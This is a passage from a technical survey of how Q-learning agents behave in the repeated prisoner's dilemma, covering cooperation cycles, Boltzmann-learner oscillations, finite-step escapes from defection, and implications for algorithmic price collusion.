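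Banchio and Mantegazza tested starting values separately at g = 1.8, with 50 runs for each pair of starting values between 15 and 40. All the runs that started in the predicted region for cooperation cooperated more than half of the time. A fraction of the runs that started in the region for defection did too, although the equations predict that none would. That fraction seems to have been large, because the colour scale on their chart begins near 0.7. Chance evidently lifts many pairs out of defection at α = 0.05. The fluid limit rules out such escapes, as the economist Olivier Compte has objected.

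### Predicted and simulated cooperation

When ε is small, a balance between rises and falls in Q_D explains the predicted shares. While the pair cooperates, occasional trials of defection raise Q_D at a rate of about (ε/2)(T − R). While the pair defects, Q_D falls at a rate of about R − P. For the rises and falls to cancel, the pair must spend roughly (ε/2)(T − R)/(R − P) times as long defecting as cooperating. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1 this ratio is 0.05 × 0.2/1.6, or 0.6%, close to the exact 0.7%. At g = 1.2, T − R is four times as large and R − P is a quarter as large, so breakdowns come sooner and last longer.

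Banchio and Mantegazza present the simulated shares only in charts. They call the match with the prediction close and attribute the remaining gap to differences that arise between the players. At g = 1.8 the gap may not be negligible. The axis on their chart of sample runs is labelled only up to 0.9, which suggests that the simulated share was some way below the predicted 0.99.

Simulations can also be expected to show less cooperation than the fluid limit, which averages out the jumps from single updates. Near the resting point with α = 0.05, each round of mutual cooperation raises Q_C by 0.0045, and one exploratory defection by the partner lowers it by 0.085. Recovering that loss takes about 19 rounds of mutual cooperation, but the partner explores defection every 20 rounds on average. When a spell of mutual defection ends, Q_C leads Q_D by at most about 0.075, the amount Q_D falls in a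 round, so one exploratory defection by either learner soon afterwards is enough to make the other defect.

### Correlated errors, not retaliation

In these runs, a learner responds to defection by defecting only because its own Q_C has dropped, and it would do the same if its payoffs had fallen for any other reason. The effect still resembles a truce that the players enforce by punishing defection. At g = 1.8, a learner that defects against a cooperating partner gains 0.2, and its partner loses 1.8. The partner soon defects as well, after which both earn 1.6 less than under mutual cooperation.

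Cooperation returns through the spontaneous coupling described earlier. The learners explore independently, but their estimation errors are correlated because each learner's payoff depends on both players' actions. They return to cooperation at the same time, so neither learns what cooperation earns against a partner that keeps defecting.

Economists disagree over whether to call this collusion. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who simulated pricing algorithms in a 2020 paper, reserve the word for schemes that reward cooperation and punish deviation, so high prices that result from a failure to optimise do not count. Banchio and Mantegazza reply that the failure here is systematic and produces the same incentives without any plan. They also point out that long periods of high prices with short price wars in between match the pattern in Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of cartels.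 In that model, market fluctuations trigger the price wars, while here the learners' own experiments do. An authority that sees only the prices would have trouble telling the two apart.

### What identical starting values leave out

Assuming that both players start with identical values removes the one-sided phases of the four-phase cycle. In any actual run, the players' estimates begin to differ as soon as one learner explores and the other does not.

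Such a difference does not die out by itself. For all four estimates to be held on the two lines Q_C = Q_D, each player's estimates must return to equality whatever the partner's greedy action is. Banchio and Mantegazza show that at γ = 0 this requires estimates above

1 + g + (1 − εg + ε²g/2)/(1 − ε)

At g = 1.5 and ε = 0.1, this is 3.45, which is more than the 3 each player gets from mutual cooperation. The resting point for identical players is at 2.92. If player A begins to defect there while B is still cooperating, A's Q_D rises above its Q_C, and the small difference between the players grows. The loops then no longer shrink to a point as α falls, and the path is the chaotic one described earlier. Banchio and Mantegazza still cite the time this path spends close to Q_C = Q_D for both players as support for their simplification.

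The long numerical run by Wunder and colleagues indicates roughly how much the simplification overstates cooperation. At ε = 0.1 and payoffs equivalent to g = 1.5, the average reward was about 2.60 per player per round. In this game, that average equals 1.1 plus 1.8 times the share of time that C is greedy, averaged over both players. The share was therefore about 83%, compared with the predicted 97%. Their α of 0.0001 was too small for the size of individual updates to matter much, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the players. However, the run covered only 100 units of time, so its starting values may have had some influence.

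Players can also differ in how much they explore. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) lets two players each choose an exploration rate before their learners begin. In his simulations with the shared-pool payoffs, the learner with the higher rate learns sooner that defection yields more, and exploits its partner until the partner learns this too. Raising one's own ε lengthens these profitable phases but reduces overall cooperation. If the rate is too high, the partner stops cooperating. Each player therefore has a reason to explore somewhat more than would be best for the two together, and in his simulations players tend to do so in equilibrium.

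Conjeaud also proves that if only one learner explores, both end up with D as their greedy action, so less exploration does not always help cooperation. A long enough run of defections by the exploring learner pushes the other's Q_C below P/(1 − γ), after which the other never plays C again. Such a run occurs with probability 1 but may take a very long time. Once both favor D, with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the exploring learner averages 1.99 per round and the other averages 2.09. If neither learner explores, some starting values lock both into permanent cooperation, without cycling.

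### Equal learning rates remove the cycle and the cooperation

Exploration affects the fluid limit by determining how fast each estimate updates. Banchio and Mantegazza define an action's relative learning rate as its estimate's update speed divided by the sum of the update speeds for all actions. For an epsilon-greedy learner at ε = 0.1, the rate is 0.95 for the greedy action and 0.05 for the other. They show that the cycle extends beyond Q-learning. For a broad class of learning rules and any prisoner's dilemma, some range of unequal learning rates produces a resting point on the line Q_C = Q_D, again for players with identical starting values.

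Equal rates have the opposite effect. In any game where every player has a dominant action, a learner from this class that updates all its estimates equally fast ends up ranking its dominant action highest. This does not require identical starting values. It holds whatever learning methods the other players use, provided they keep trying all their actions.

Suppose that a learner in the prisoner's dilemma updates both estimates in every round, the remedy for spontaneous coupling mentioned earlier. The γ·max Q term then cancels out of the gap Q_D − Q_C. In the pool game, defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so the gap moves a fraction α of the way towards 2 − g in every round. If Q_C starts 1 higher than Q_D, with g = 1.8 and α = 0.05, Q_D overtakes Q_C after 35 rounds and stays higher.

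This method is called synchronous or counterfactual updating. It requires the learner to know what the other action would have earned. In the pool game, this means the learner has to know the payoffs and work out its partner's move from the reward it received.

A learner without this information can instead divide each update by the probability of the action it just played. Banchio and Mantegazza show that this also equalises the learning rates on average, and frequency-adjusted Q-learning applies a similar correction to Boltzmann learners. But the correction makes single observations very influential. At ε = 0.1, it multiplies each update of the less-played action by 20, so with α = 0.05 a single trial completely replaces the old estimate. The theorem applies in the limit of very small steps, where this noise disappears.

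Both remedies work by removing the estimation error that cooperation depends on. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the equations predict an average reward of 3.51 for identical learners that cycle and 2.08 for learners that have correctly identified defection as the better action. More accurate learning therefore lowers each player's average reward by about 40%. No setting in this analysis stops the breakdowns while preserving the periods of cooperation between them, although less exploration reduces the share of time spent in breakdowns.

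When the learners are sellers setting prices, losing cooperation means more competition. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design and Pricing*, simulated two firms that each choose among 100 prices for the same product. Banchio and Mantegazza report that prices stayed above the competitive level when each firm's learner updated its estimate only for the price it had charged, and became competitive when it updated its estimates for all prices. They reproduce this contrast in a game with two prices, 0.5 and 2, whose profits form a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.25, R = 1, P = 0.625 and S = 0. They also prove that with all 100 prices and a unit cost of 2, firms that update every price equally fast and explore a little learn to charge either 2.03 or 2.13, the two lowest prices above cost. Collusion may fall even if firms don't know the exact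 profits they would have earned at other prices. According to Conjeaud, Asker and colleagues found that telling the learners only that demand falls as prices rise reduced collusion substantially.

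## Boltzmann learners: long cooperation that ends in oscillation

Boltzmann learners shift gradually between cooperation and defection instead of switching abruptly as epsilon-greedy learners do. The standard equations for such learners, from 2003, predict that a pair in the prisoner's dilemma soon settles into mostly defecting, whatever the discount factor γ. When Goll and colleagues simulated the algorithm itself, one pair cooperated for about two million rounds, then stopped, and eventually oscillated without ever settling.

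### The replicator equations

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, described Q-learning with the replicator dynamics, a set of equations from evolutionary biology. In the biological version, a type's share of the population grows if its members reproduce faster than average. In the learning version, an action's probability grows if the action earns more than the learner's average payoff. If a player cooperates with probability p, the equation for two actions is

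dp/dt = α p(1 − p) · [ (V_C − V_D)/τ − ln(p/(1 − p)) ]

Here V_C and V_D are the expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting against the partner's current mixture of actions, and t counts rounds. The first term in the brackets shifts p towards the action that earns more. The second term comes from exploration and pulls p back towards one half. Tuyls and colleagues relate it to mutation, which keeps rare types from dying out.

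Goll and colleagues use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Against a partner who cooperates with probability q, defecting then earns 1 + q more than cooperating. The equation is easier to follow when written for the gap G = Q_D − Q_C:

dG/dt = α · [ (1 + q) − G ]

Each round, the gap moves a fraction α of the way towards the current advantage of defecting. At α = 0.01 it covers half the distance in 69 rounds, so a pair settles within a few hundred. Both players then cooperate with the same probability p, which satisfies p = 1/(1 + exp((1 + p)/τ)). At τ = 1 the solution is 23%. It rises towards 50% at high temperatures and falls towards zero, the Nash equilibrium, at low ones. Economists call such a resting point a logit quantal response equilibrium. Each player favours the better action but sometimes chooses the worse one, less often when the difference in payoff is larger.

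Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, proved that these equations cannot produce a lasting cycle. At any temperature above zero, the area of a patch of starting points, measured in suitable coordinates, shrinks steadily as the points move. A repeating cycle would be a closed loop that paths starting inside could never cross, so the area inside would stay the same, which contradicts the shrinking. The prisoner's dilemma has only one resting point away from the extremes of pure cooperation and pure defection, so every pair of learners that mixes its actions must end there.

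Kianercy and Galstyan noted that, by contrast, some of the epsilon-greedy learners studied by Wunder and colleagues never settle. They attributed this to abrupt switching between greedy actions. If that is right, smooth Boltzmann probabilities would be enough to prevent cycling. But the equations also differ from Q-learning in a way unrelated to smoothness.

### Equations for a different learner

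The equation for G contains no γ because the γ·max Q term cancels out of the gap. As with synchronous updating, this cancellation requires the learner to update both estimates equally fast, which an ordinary Q-learner does not do.

Kianercy and Galstyan did state the assumption they needed, which is that their learner samples its actions over a short interval, works out the average reward for each, and updates every estimate at the end. They warn in a footnote that a learner that updates after each move would rarely revise its estimates for actions it seldom plays. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, likewise assume that learners play many rounds between changes to their action probabilities. Goll and colleagues list both papers among those that do not mention the mismatch with ordinary Q-learning, although Kianercy and Galstyan's footnote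 partly addresses it. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) still presents the equations as a continuous-time approximation of Q-learning.

Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls, one of the authors of the 2003 paper, identified the mismatch in 2010. They kept the equations and changed the algorithm to fit them. In their version, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, a learner that plays action a with probability π_a multiplies the learning rate by

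min(β/π_a, 1)

where β is a new setting between 0 and 1. Take β = 0.1 and a learner that defects 90% of the time. It multiplies its updates of Q_D by 0.11 and leaves its updates of Q_C at full size. Per round, each estimate then moves on average at a tenth of the rate α.

The cap at 1 keeps each update within the size α allows, but it also limits the correction. If the same learner defected 99% of the time, Q_C would receive full-size updates in only 1% of rounds and move a tenth as fast as Q_D. The adjustment works only while the learner plays both actions with probability β or more. *Addressing the Policy-bias of Q-learning by Repeating Updates* (2013) cites practical limits of this kind and proposes repeated updates as an alternative.

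Within its working range, the adjusted algorithm behaves as the equations predict. *Learning against Learning*, a thesis on the evolutionary analysis of learning algorithms, proves that the adjusted algorithm converges in two-player, two-action games to points whose distance from a Nash equilibrium depends on the amount of exploration. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) shows that the equations also describe learners that update from very large batches of play. For the original algorithm, the equations give the wrong speed, leave out the effect of γ and, at some settings, predict the wrong outcome.

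### Weighting each update by the chance of making it

Goll and colleagues changed the equations instead of the algorithm. They start from the ordinary update rule and calculate its expected result, given the current Q-values:

expected new Q_a = Q_a + α · π_a · [ V_a + γ · max(Q_C, Q_D) − Q_a ]

The only addition is the factor π_a, the probability that the learner plays action a and therefore updates Q_a. Wunder and colleagues' equations for epsilon-greedy learners have the same form, but their π_a takes only two fixed values. Under Boltzmann exploration, π_a varies with the Q-values and can become extremely small. Shuyue Hu and colleagues had already included these update frequencies in a 2022 model of large populations, but only for γ = 0.

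With this factor, the two cooperation probabilities are no longer enough to predict what happens next. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 10% against a partner who cooperates half the time, at τ = 1, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.01. Many pairs of Q-values give that 10%, because it depends only on the difference between them, which is 2.2 here. The table shows the expected changes for two such pairs.

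| Q_C and Q_D | Change in Q_C | Change in Q_D | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 and 1.1 | +0.003 | +0.025 | +0.022 |
| 23.9 and 26.1 | −0.002 | −0.020 | −0.018 |

Both players behave identically now, but the player with low estimates is about to defect more and the player with high estimates is about to defect less. In both cases Q_D changes more than Q_C because the player updates it nine times as often. Q_D rises if it starts too low and falls if it starts too high. The replicator equation gives the same change, −0.007, for both players, so a correct model must follow all four Q-values of the pair.

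### Two million rounds of cooperation

Goll and colleagues ran the algorithm with α = 0.01, τ = 1 and γ = 0.8. In one run, both players began with Q-values close to zero. Player 1 had Q_C = 1.1 and Q_D = −1.1, which gave a cooperation probability of 0.9, and player 2 had 0.4 and −0.4, which gave 0.7. After a few hundred rounds both were cooperating almost all the time, and they kept this up for about two million rounds.

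The expected-update equation explains the length of this spell. Under steady mutual cooperation, Q_C rises towards R/(1 − γ) = 15. Q_D is updated only when the player defects, and defections become exponentially rarer as the gap between Q_C and Q_D widens. With this run's starting values, player 2's Q_D has reached only about 2.6 by the time exploration has nearly stopped. With Q_C at 15, the gap is 12.4, and player 2 defects about once in 240,000 rounds.

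When player 2 tries defecting, it earns 5, and the target for its Q_D is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. Q_D moves 1% of the way there, rising by about 0.14, which shortens the expected wait for the next defection by 13%. Defections gradually become more frequent, and Q_D catches up with Q_C after about 1.8 million rounds on average. Player 1's Q_D stops much lower, at about −0.6, so player 1 hardly ever tries defecting. Player 2, the less cooperative of the two at the start, ends the cooperation.

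An epsilon-greedy learner explores at a fixed minimum rate, so the length of a cooperative spell grows only in proportion to 1/ε. A Boltzmann learner has no such minimum, and its expected wait grows roughly with exp(G/τ), where G is now the lead of Q_C over Q_D. If Q_D had stopped 1 lower in this run, cooperation would have lasted about two and a half times as long. Small chance differences in the first few hundred rounds can therefore greatly change when cooperation ends. Goll and colleagues caution that their deterministic model captures the timescale but not the timing of a particular run.

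During this metastable phase the action probabilities barely change, but they are not at an equilibrium of the learning process. Someone who recorded only the players' moves could reasonably conclude that they had learned to cooperate permanently. However, Q_D rises slowly while the probabilities look constant, so Goll and colleagues recommend tracking all the Q-values.

Metastable cooperation is also easy to exploit. Suppose player 1 were replaced by a program that always defects. Player 2 would receive 0 in nearly every round, but its Q_C would fall by only 0.2% each time, because the update adds back γ·Q_C. Q_C would take about 550 rounds to fall from 15 to 5, and player 2 would keep cooperating almost all of that time, earning the defector 5 a round. In the long cooperative spell, each player cooperates because it has almost stopped testing defection, not because the other enforces cooperation.

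The discount factor γ affects how large the gap between Q_C and Q_D can grow. At γ = 0, Q_C cannot exceed 3, so a player whose Q_D stayed at −0.7 would still defect about once in 40 rounds. At γ = 0.97, Q_C can climb towards 100, and a gap of just 30 would mean about one defection in 10 trillion rounds. In one calculation at that setting, Goll and colleagues started both players at 90% cooperation with Q-values in the sixties. They report that the pair keeps cooperating for longer than any feasible simulation could run.

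### From one-sided defection to oscillation

When cooperation broke down, the pair entered a second metastable phase before going to the resting point at 23%. In this phase, one player defects almost always and the other cooperates about a quarter of the time. Goll and colleagues analyse it in a separate run that reached the phase directly. The players in that run began with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48 and all four Q-values within 0.04 of zero.

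All the estimates rise at first. Defecting pays more, so Q_D rises faster than Q_C and both players cooperate less, with player 2 slightly ahead. Once player 2 defects nearly all the time, player 1 earns 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Player 1's estimates then move towards these targets:

Q_C: 0 + γ/(1 − γ) = 4

Q_D: 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 5

The gap of 1 gives player 1 a cooperation probability of 27%. Against this partner, player 2 should eventually reach a Q_C of about 9.1 and a Q_D of about 10.4, which would make it cooperate about 22% of the time. But player 2 is mostly defecting, so its Q_D soon gets near 10.4 while its Q_C lags far behind. If Q_C were 2, player 2 would cooperate once in about 4,400 rounds, and each cooperation would raise Q_C by about 0.07. At that pace, Q_C would need around 75,000 rounds to catch up. The phase lasted about 70,000 rounds in the run.

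The delay favours player 2, who earns about 2.1 a round while player 1 earns about 0.7. Player 1 keeps cooperating a quarter of the time because, at τ = 1, a gap of 1 between its value estimates for the two actions is too small to suppress cooperation. Player 2 defects consistently because its estimate for cooperating is out of date.

As player 2's Q_C approaches its Q_D, player 2 begins to cooperate, which raises the payoffs of both of player 1's actions. Player 1 plays D more often, so its Q_D rises first and its cooperation drops almost to zero. Player 1's defection then lowers player 2's frequently updated Q_D, which brings it closer to Q_C. Player 2 therefore cooperates even more, and the two players have swapped roles.

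The same sequence then repeats in the other direction, but faster, because the neglected estimates no longer start near zero. From then on, the players keep switching roles. Each adapts to what the other was doing some time ago. Researchers in multi-agent learning call this the moving target problem.

This oscillation differs from the epsilon-greedy cycle, in which both players return to joint cooperation each time they go through the four phases. Here, play mainly alternates between one player defecting and the other defecting. The two million rounds of cooperation in the first run resulted from the starting values and did not recur as part of the oscillation.

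### When the resting point becomes unstable

Goll and colleagues' equation has the same resting point as the replicator equation, because the expected change in every estimate is zero there and scaling it by an update frequency keeps it at zero. γ raises both estimates by the same amount at that point, so it does not affect the probabilities either. At τ = 1 and γ = 0.8, each player has a Q_C of 8.3 and a Q_D of 9.5 and cooperates with probability 23%, the same as at γ = 0.

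The discount factor γ changes whether a pair of learners slightly away from this point returns to it. Goll and colleagues calculated how small deviations in the four Q-values grow or shrink from one round to the next, and found three cases at τ = 1.

| Discount factor at τ = 1 | Behaviour near the resting point |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.75 | Paths spiral inwards and settle |
| About 0.75 to 0.95 | Paths of unlike players spiral outwards to a stable loop |
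| Above about 0.95 | Unlike players move apart without spiralling |

The change at γ = 0.75 is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Below this threshold, the Q-values spiral in to a fixed point. Above it, the fixed point is unstable, and the Q-values settle onto a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby paths approach and then follow. The bifurcation is supercritical, so the loop is stable and starts out very small, and the swings grow gradually as γ rises past the threshold. Near the threshold, one circuit takes about 3,300 rounds at α = 0.01.

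Above about 0.95, the resting point is a saddle. Identical players still approach it, but any difference between them moves them away from it.

The threshold depends on the balance between feedback and damping. Suppose player 1 cooperates slightly less than player 2. Player 1 then faces the more cooperative partner, so both of its actions earn more than before. Its Q_D rises first, because it plays D more often, and it cooperates even less. Player 2 faces the less cooperative partner, so its Q_D falls first and it cooperates more. A small difference between the players therefore tends to grow.

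Both estimates tend to return to their own targets, which works against this growth. For Q_D, the return is slower when γ is larger. If Q_D is 1 too high, its target γ·Q_D is too high by γ, so the error that drives the correction is only 1 − γ. At γ = 0.8, Q_D recovers from a disturbance at a fifth of its speed at γ = 0.

For differences between the players, the stability equations reduce to a condition on the following quantity, where s = p(1 − p)/τ measures how strongly the cooperation probability responds to the gap:

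s · [ (T − P)(1 − p) − (R − S)p ] − p − (1 − γ)(1 − p)

Differences grow if the expression is positive and die out if it is negative. The first term is the feedback, and the other two are the damping from Q_C and Q_D. At τ = 1, where p is 0.227, the expression is 0.42 − 0.23 − 0.77(1 − γ), which rises from −0.58 at γ = 0 to zero at γ ≈ 0.75.

At γ = 0, then, the replicator equations correctly predict where play ends for these payoffs, although real learners take different paths from the predicted ones. Kianercy and Galstyan left γ out of their learning rule, so their prediction of where play ends still holds in this example. Their explanation of the epsilon-greedy cycles holds up less well, because Goll and colleagues' learners also fail to settle, even though they have no abrupt switches. Both kinds of learner have unequal update frequencies. Goll and colleagues add that similar oscillations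 don't always require a discount factor above zero, since other mechanisms can cause them at γ = 0 in public goods games with several players.

### The effect of temperature

Goll and colleagues repeated the stability analysis at τ = 0.3 and τ = 10 and found that the effect of γ depends on temperature. Solving their equations for these temperatures and for τ = 0.5 gives the following values.

| Temperature τ | Cooperation at the resting point | Unstable for γ above | Saddle for γ above |
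|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 46% | never | never |

At τ = 10 the players choose almost at random. A gap of 1 between the estimates changes the cooperation probability by only about 2.5 percentage points, so the feedback is too weak to overcome the damping. With these payoffs, the resting point is stable at every γ below 1 when τ is above about 1.4.

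Lowering the temperature at first makes oscillation possible at smaller discount factors, but the trend eventually reverses. At τ = 0.3, the resting point becomes unstable only at a higher γ than at τ = 0.5. The players cooperate so rarely there that a change in the gap has little effect on how often they do, which weakens the feedback. A designer could therefore prevent oscillation by raising the temperature above 1.4 or lowering it a long way.

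A very low temperature has a different disadvantage. Metastable phases last much longer, because the wait for a trial grows with exp(G/τ). In the run with two million rounds of cooperation, player 2's gap of 12.4 meant one trial in 240,000 rounds at τ = 1. The same gap would mean fewer than one in 10^17 at τ = 0.3, and about one in four or five at τ = 10. At low temperatures, a pair can get stuck away from the resting point for an entire simulation, so the point's stability does little to predict what the simulation will show.

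### Starting values and differences between the players

The overall level of the initial Q-values matters, and so does the difference between the players. Goll and colleagues varied the level by centring each player's initial estimates on a base value of either 0 or 25, with γ = 0.8. A base of 0 is the value of receiving the worst payoff for ever, and 25 is the value of receiving the best payoff for ever.

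Some pairs that began with high cooperation probabilities entered the long cooperative phase from the low base, but none did from the high base. All pairs with unlike players went on to oscillate at γ = 0.8, while at γ = 0 they all ended near the resting point from either base. This comparison is based on only five runs for each starting point.

As with epsilon-greedy learners, the estimate for the most-played action rises faster than the other when both are rising and falls faster when both are falling. A Boltzmann learner whose estimates start too low therefore plays its leading action more and more and almost stops exploring. One whose estimates start too high keeps switching to the other action, which keeps both estimates fairly up to date until they reach realistic levels.

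Optimistic starting values thus have different effects under the two exploration rules. They led epsilon-greedy pairs into a cycle with a lot of cooperation in Banchio and Mantegazza's shared-pool game, but kept Boltzmann pairs from cooperating for long in Goll and colleagues' simulations.

The long-run outcome depends on whether the players differ. If two players have identical Q-values, the feedback that drives players apart does not operate. When both cooperate more, Q_D rises faster than Q_C for both, so both then cooperate less and the deviation corrects itself. In the deterministic equation, identical players therefore converge to the resting point even at γ = 0.8, but the smallest difference in their probabilities is enough to make them end up on the loop instead. Two real learners almost never stay identical, so simulations of the algorithm will not normally show this convergence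 to the resting point.

Even this convergence can take a very long time. When both players start at 90% cooperation from the low base, the equation predicts a long cooperative phase before they reach 23%. Goll and colleagues give its length as 4 × 10^7 steps in a caption but four billion in the main text. The equation supports the caption's figure. From these starting values, Q_D stops at about −0.7 when Q_C approaches 15, so the probability of defecting is one in six million. Each defection raises Q_D by about 0.18, so the expected time for Q_D to catch up is just under 40 million rounds.

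The players in the two-million-round run differed from this pair only in that player 2 began at 70% cooperation instead of 90%. This difference made the cooperative phase about 20 times shorter and caused the players to oscillate instead of eventually converging.

Equal update frequencies would prevent both the long cooperation and the oscillation in this game. Goll and colleagues mention frequency-adjusted updates, batch learning and epsilon-greedy exploration as ways to reduce the moving target problem, but they think all three only treat symptoms, since each learner's environment would still change as its partner learned. Epsilon-greedy exploration is the least convincing of the three. It sets a minimum rate of exploration and so limits how stale an estimate can become, but the pairs that Wunder and colleagues studied kept cycling with it.

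## Finite learning steps: how chance moves learners into and out of defection

The differential equations replace each random trial with its average effect. For epsilon-greedy pairs at low exploration rates, they predict either a cycle that keeps returning to cooperation or permanent mutual defection, depending on the starting values. With larger learning steps, a few trials in quick succession can change both players' greedy actions, so chance can move a pair from the cycle into defection or out of defection.

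### Bursts of cooperation

Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, simulated pairs of memoryless epsilon-greedy learners with T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1, S = −0.5 and γ = 0.95. He multiplies Q-values by 1 − γ, so an estimate of 1 means a steady payoff of 1 per round. The estimates quoted here from his simulations use the same scale. For each setting, he ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds, starting in defection with Q_C = 0.95 and Q_D = 1 for both players.

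From this start, the differential equations predict permanent defection at any exploration rate. But at α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, 92% of the simulated pairs escaped defection at least once. In the run that Compte plots, the estimates stay near 1, with occasional peaks, while the players defect. At round 2,120 both players switch to cooperation and their estimates rise. Cooperation then alternates with "disorganized phases", in which most rounds are mutual defection or defection by one player. Eventually one of these phases lasts so long that the estimates drop below 1, and near-constant defection returns. Across all runs at this setting, both players cooperated in 16% of rounds and both defected in 73%.

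The disorganised phases resemble the one-sided phases of the four-phase cycle. While a player's higher estimate is between P and R, mutual cooperation raises Q_C and mutual defection lowers Q_D, so both outcomes push the player toward cooperation. One-sided defection pushes both players toward defection, because it lowers the cooperator's Q_C and raises the defector's Q_D. These two changes differ in size, so the players' greedy actions rarely switch in the same round. Further rounds of one-sided and mutual defection bring each player's two estimates close together, until both players happen to favour cooperation at the same time.

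Mutual defection offsets the effect of one-sided defection by lowering Q_D, but each round lowers it less as it approaches 1. At α = 0.5, if a player's estimates are both 1.4, cooperating alone lowers its Q_C by 0.0475, while a round of mutual defection lowers its Q_D by 0.01. It takes about five rounds of mutual defection to offset one round of cooperating alone. When both estimates are 1.1, it takes 16. If the players don't return to cooperation before their estimates fall this low, they are likely to end up in lasting defection.

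### Why both players must try cooperation together

During a defection phase, each player tries C with probability ε/2. If its partner defects in that round, the player receives S, which keeps its Q_C low. The partner receives T, so its Q_D rises and it becomes less likely to switch. Only a round in which both players try C raises Q_C for both. The chance of this is (ε/2)², or 1 in 400 at ε = 0.1 and 1 in 40,000 at ε = 0.01. A run of 10,000 rounds of defection would contain about 25 such rounds at the higher rate, but most runs at the lower rate would contain none.

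One joint trial may not be enough. After many lone trials against a defecting partner, Q_C settles (1 − γ)(P − S) below Q_D, which is 0.075 for Compte's payoffs. Each joint trial moves it a fraction α of the way towards a point (1 − γ)(R − P) above Q_D. If no lone trials come in between, the number of joint trials needed is the smallest n for which

(1 − α)^n < (R − P)/(R − S)

The factor 1 − γ cancels out. For Compte's payoffs the right-hand side is 0.4, so a pair needs two joint trials at α = 0.5, three at α = 0.3 and nine at α = 0.1. The joint trials have to come close together, because at ε = 0.1 each player makes 19 lone trials for every joint one, and each lone trial lowers Q_C again. This fits the shares of runs that escaped from defection within 10,000 rounds.

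| Exploration rate | Escaped at α = 0.1 | Escaped at α = 0.3 | Escaped at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.025 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| ε = 0.05 | 0% | 6% | 27% |
| ε = 0.075 | 0% | 10% | 67% |
| ε = 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 92% |
| ε = 0.125 | 0% | 29% | 98% |
| ε = 0.15 | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| ε = 0.175 | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| ε = 0.2 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

The formula also helps explain why many of Banchio and Mantegazza's pairs escaped at α = 0.05. In their shared-pool game at g = 1.8, a player who cooperates alone earns only 0.2 less than under mutual defection, while mutual cooperation earns each player 1.6 more. Three joint trials are enough to escape, compared with 18 for Compte's payoffs at the same α.

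### The price of an easy escape

Compte argues that faster learning and more exploration make it easier to escape defection but also shorten cooperation. His average payoffs support this for exploration. In his game, a pair's average payoff minus 1 equals the share of rounds in which both cooperate. With α = 0.5, this share rises from 2% at ε = 0.025 to a peak of 18% at ε = 0.075, then falls to 7% at ε = 0.2, even though every run escapes defection at ε = 0.2.

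The evidence on learning speed is less direct. Pairs that started in defection cooperated at least as much at α = 0.5 as at α = 0.3 for every exploration rate tested, so easier escapes from defection made up for any loss of cooperation. The drawback of faster learning appears in runs that start from favourable values. With S = 0 instead of −0.5 and α = 0.1, the pair that Compte plots keeps returning quickly to cooperation. At α = 0.5, cooperation breaks down sooner because a single trial of defection against a cooperating partner moves Q_D halfway to a target above Q_C.

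A learner can also get trapped when its partner does not learn. Compte tested a Q-learner against a program that switched from a friendly to a hostile state with probability 1% per round if the learner cooperated and 5% if it defected. The program switched back with probability 5% per round, but only if the learner cooperated. The learner received 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting in the friendly state, and −0.5 and 1 in the hostile state, so constant cooperation would earn about 1.58 a round. The Q-learner earned between 0.88 and 1.05 at the settings tested, because it could not observe the program's state and often stopped cooperating before the program had turned friendly again.

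### When payoffs are random

Chance can also come from the payoffs. In another set of simulations, each player received either 5 or 0 and paid 2.5 to cooperate. The probability of receiving 5 was 20% if neither player cooperated, 50% if one did and 90% if both did. The expected payoffs were therefore T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Compte compared runs in which both players always received the same draw with runs in which their draws were independent, using α = 0.1 and 200,000 rounds per run.

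| ε | Mutual cooperation, shared draws | Mutual cooperation, independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 6% |

With shared draws, a streak of unlucky draws during mutual defection lowers Q_D for both players at once, and both may then switch to cooperation without a joint trial. Less exploration therefore means more cooperation in these runs. With independent draws, one player comes to prefer cooperation sooner, after a median of 17 rounds compared with 23 at ε = 0.1. But its partner is usually still defecting, so the attempt to cooperate fails.

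### A built-in bias towards cooperation

Compte then gave each player a bias b. A biased player cooperates if Q_C + b exceeds Q_D, and it learns and explores as before. He tested biases of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 with the original fixed payoffs, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

| Bias of player 1 | Bias of player 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
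| 0.04 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

A small bias toward cooperation makes it much easier to escape defection. When α = 0.5, one joint trial of cooperation raises Q_C from 0.925 to 0.9875. This is still below Q_D, which is 1, so an unbiased player would keep defecting, but a player with a bias of 0.02 would cooperate. At the equilibrium where each player has a bias of 0.04, long defection phases disappear and the players alternate between cooperation and short disorganised phases.

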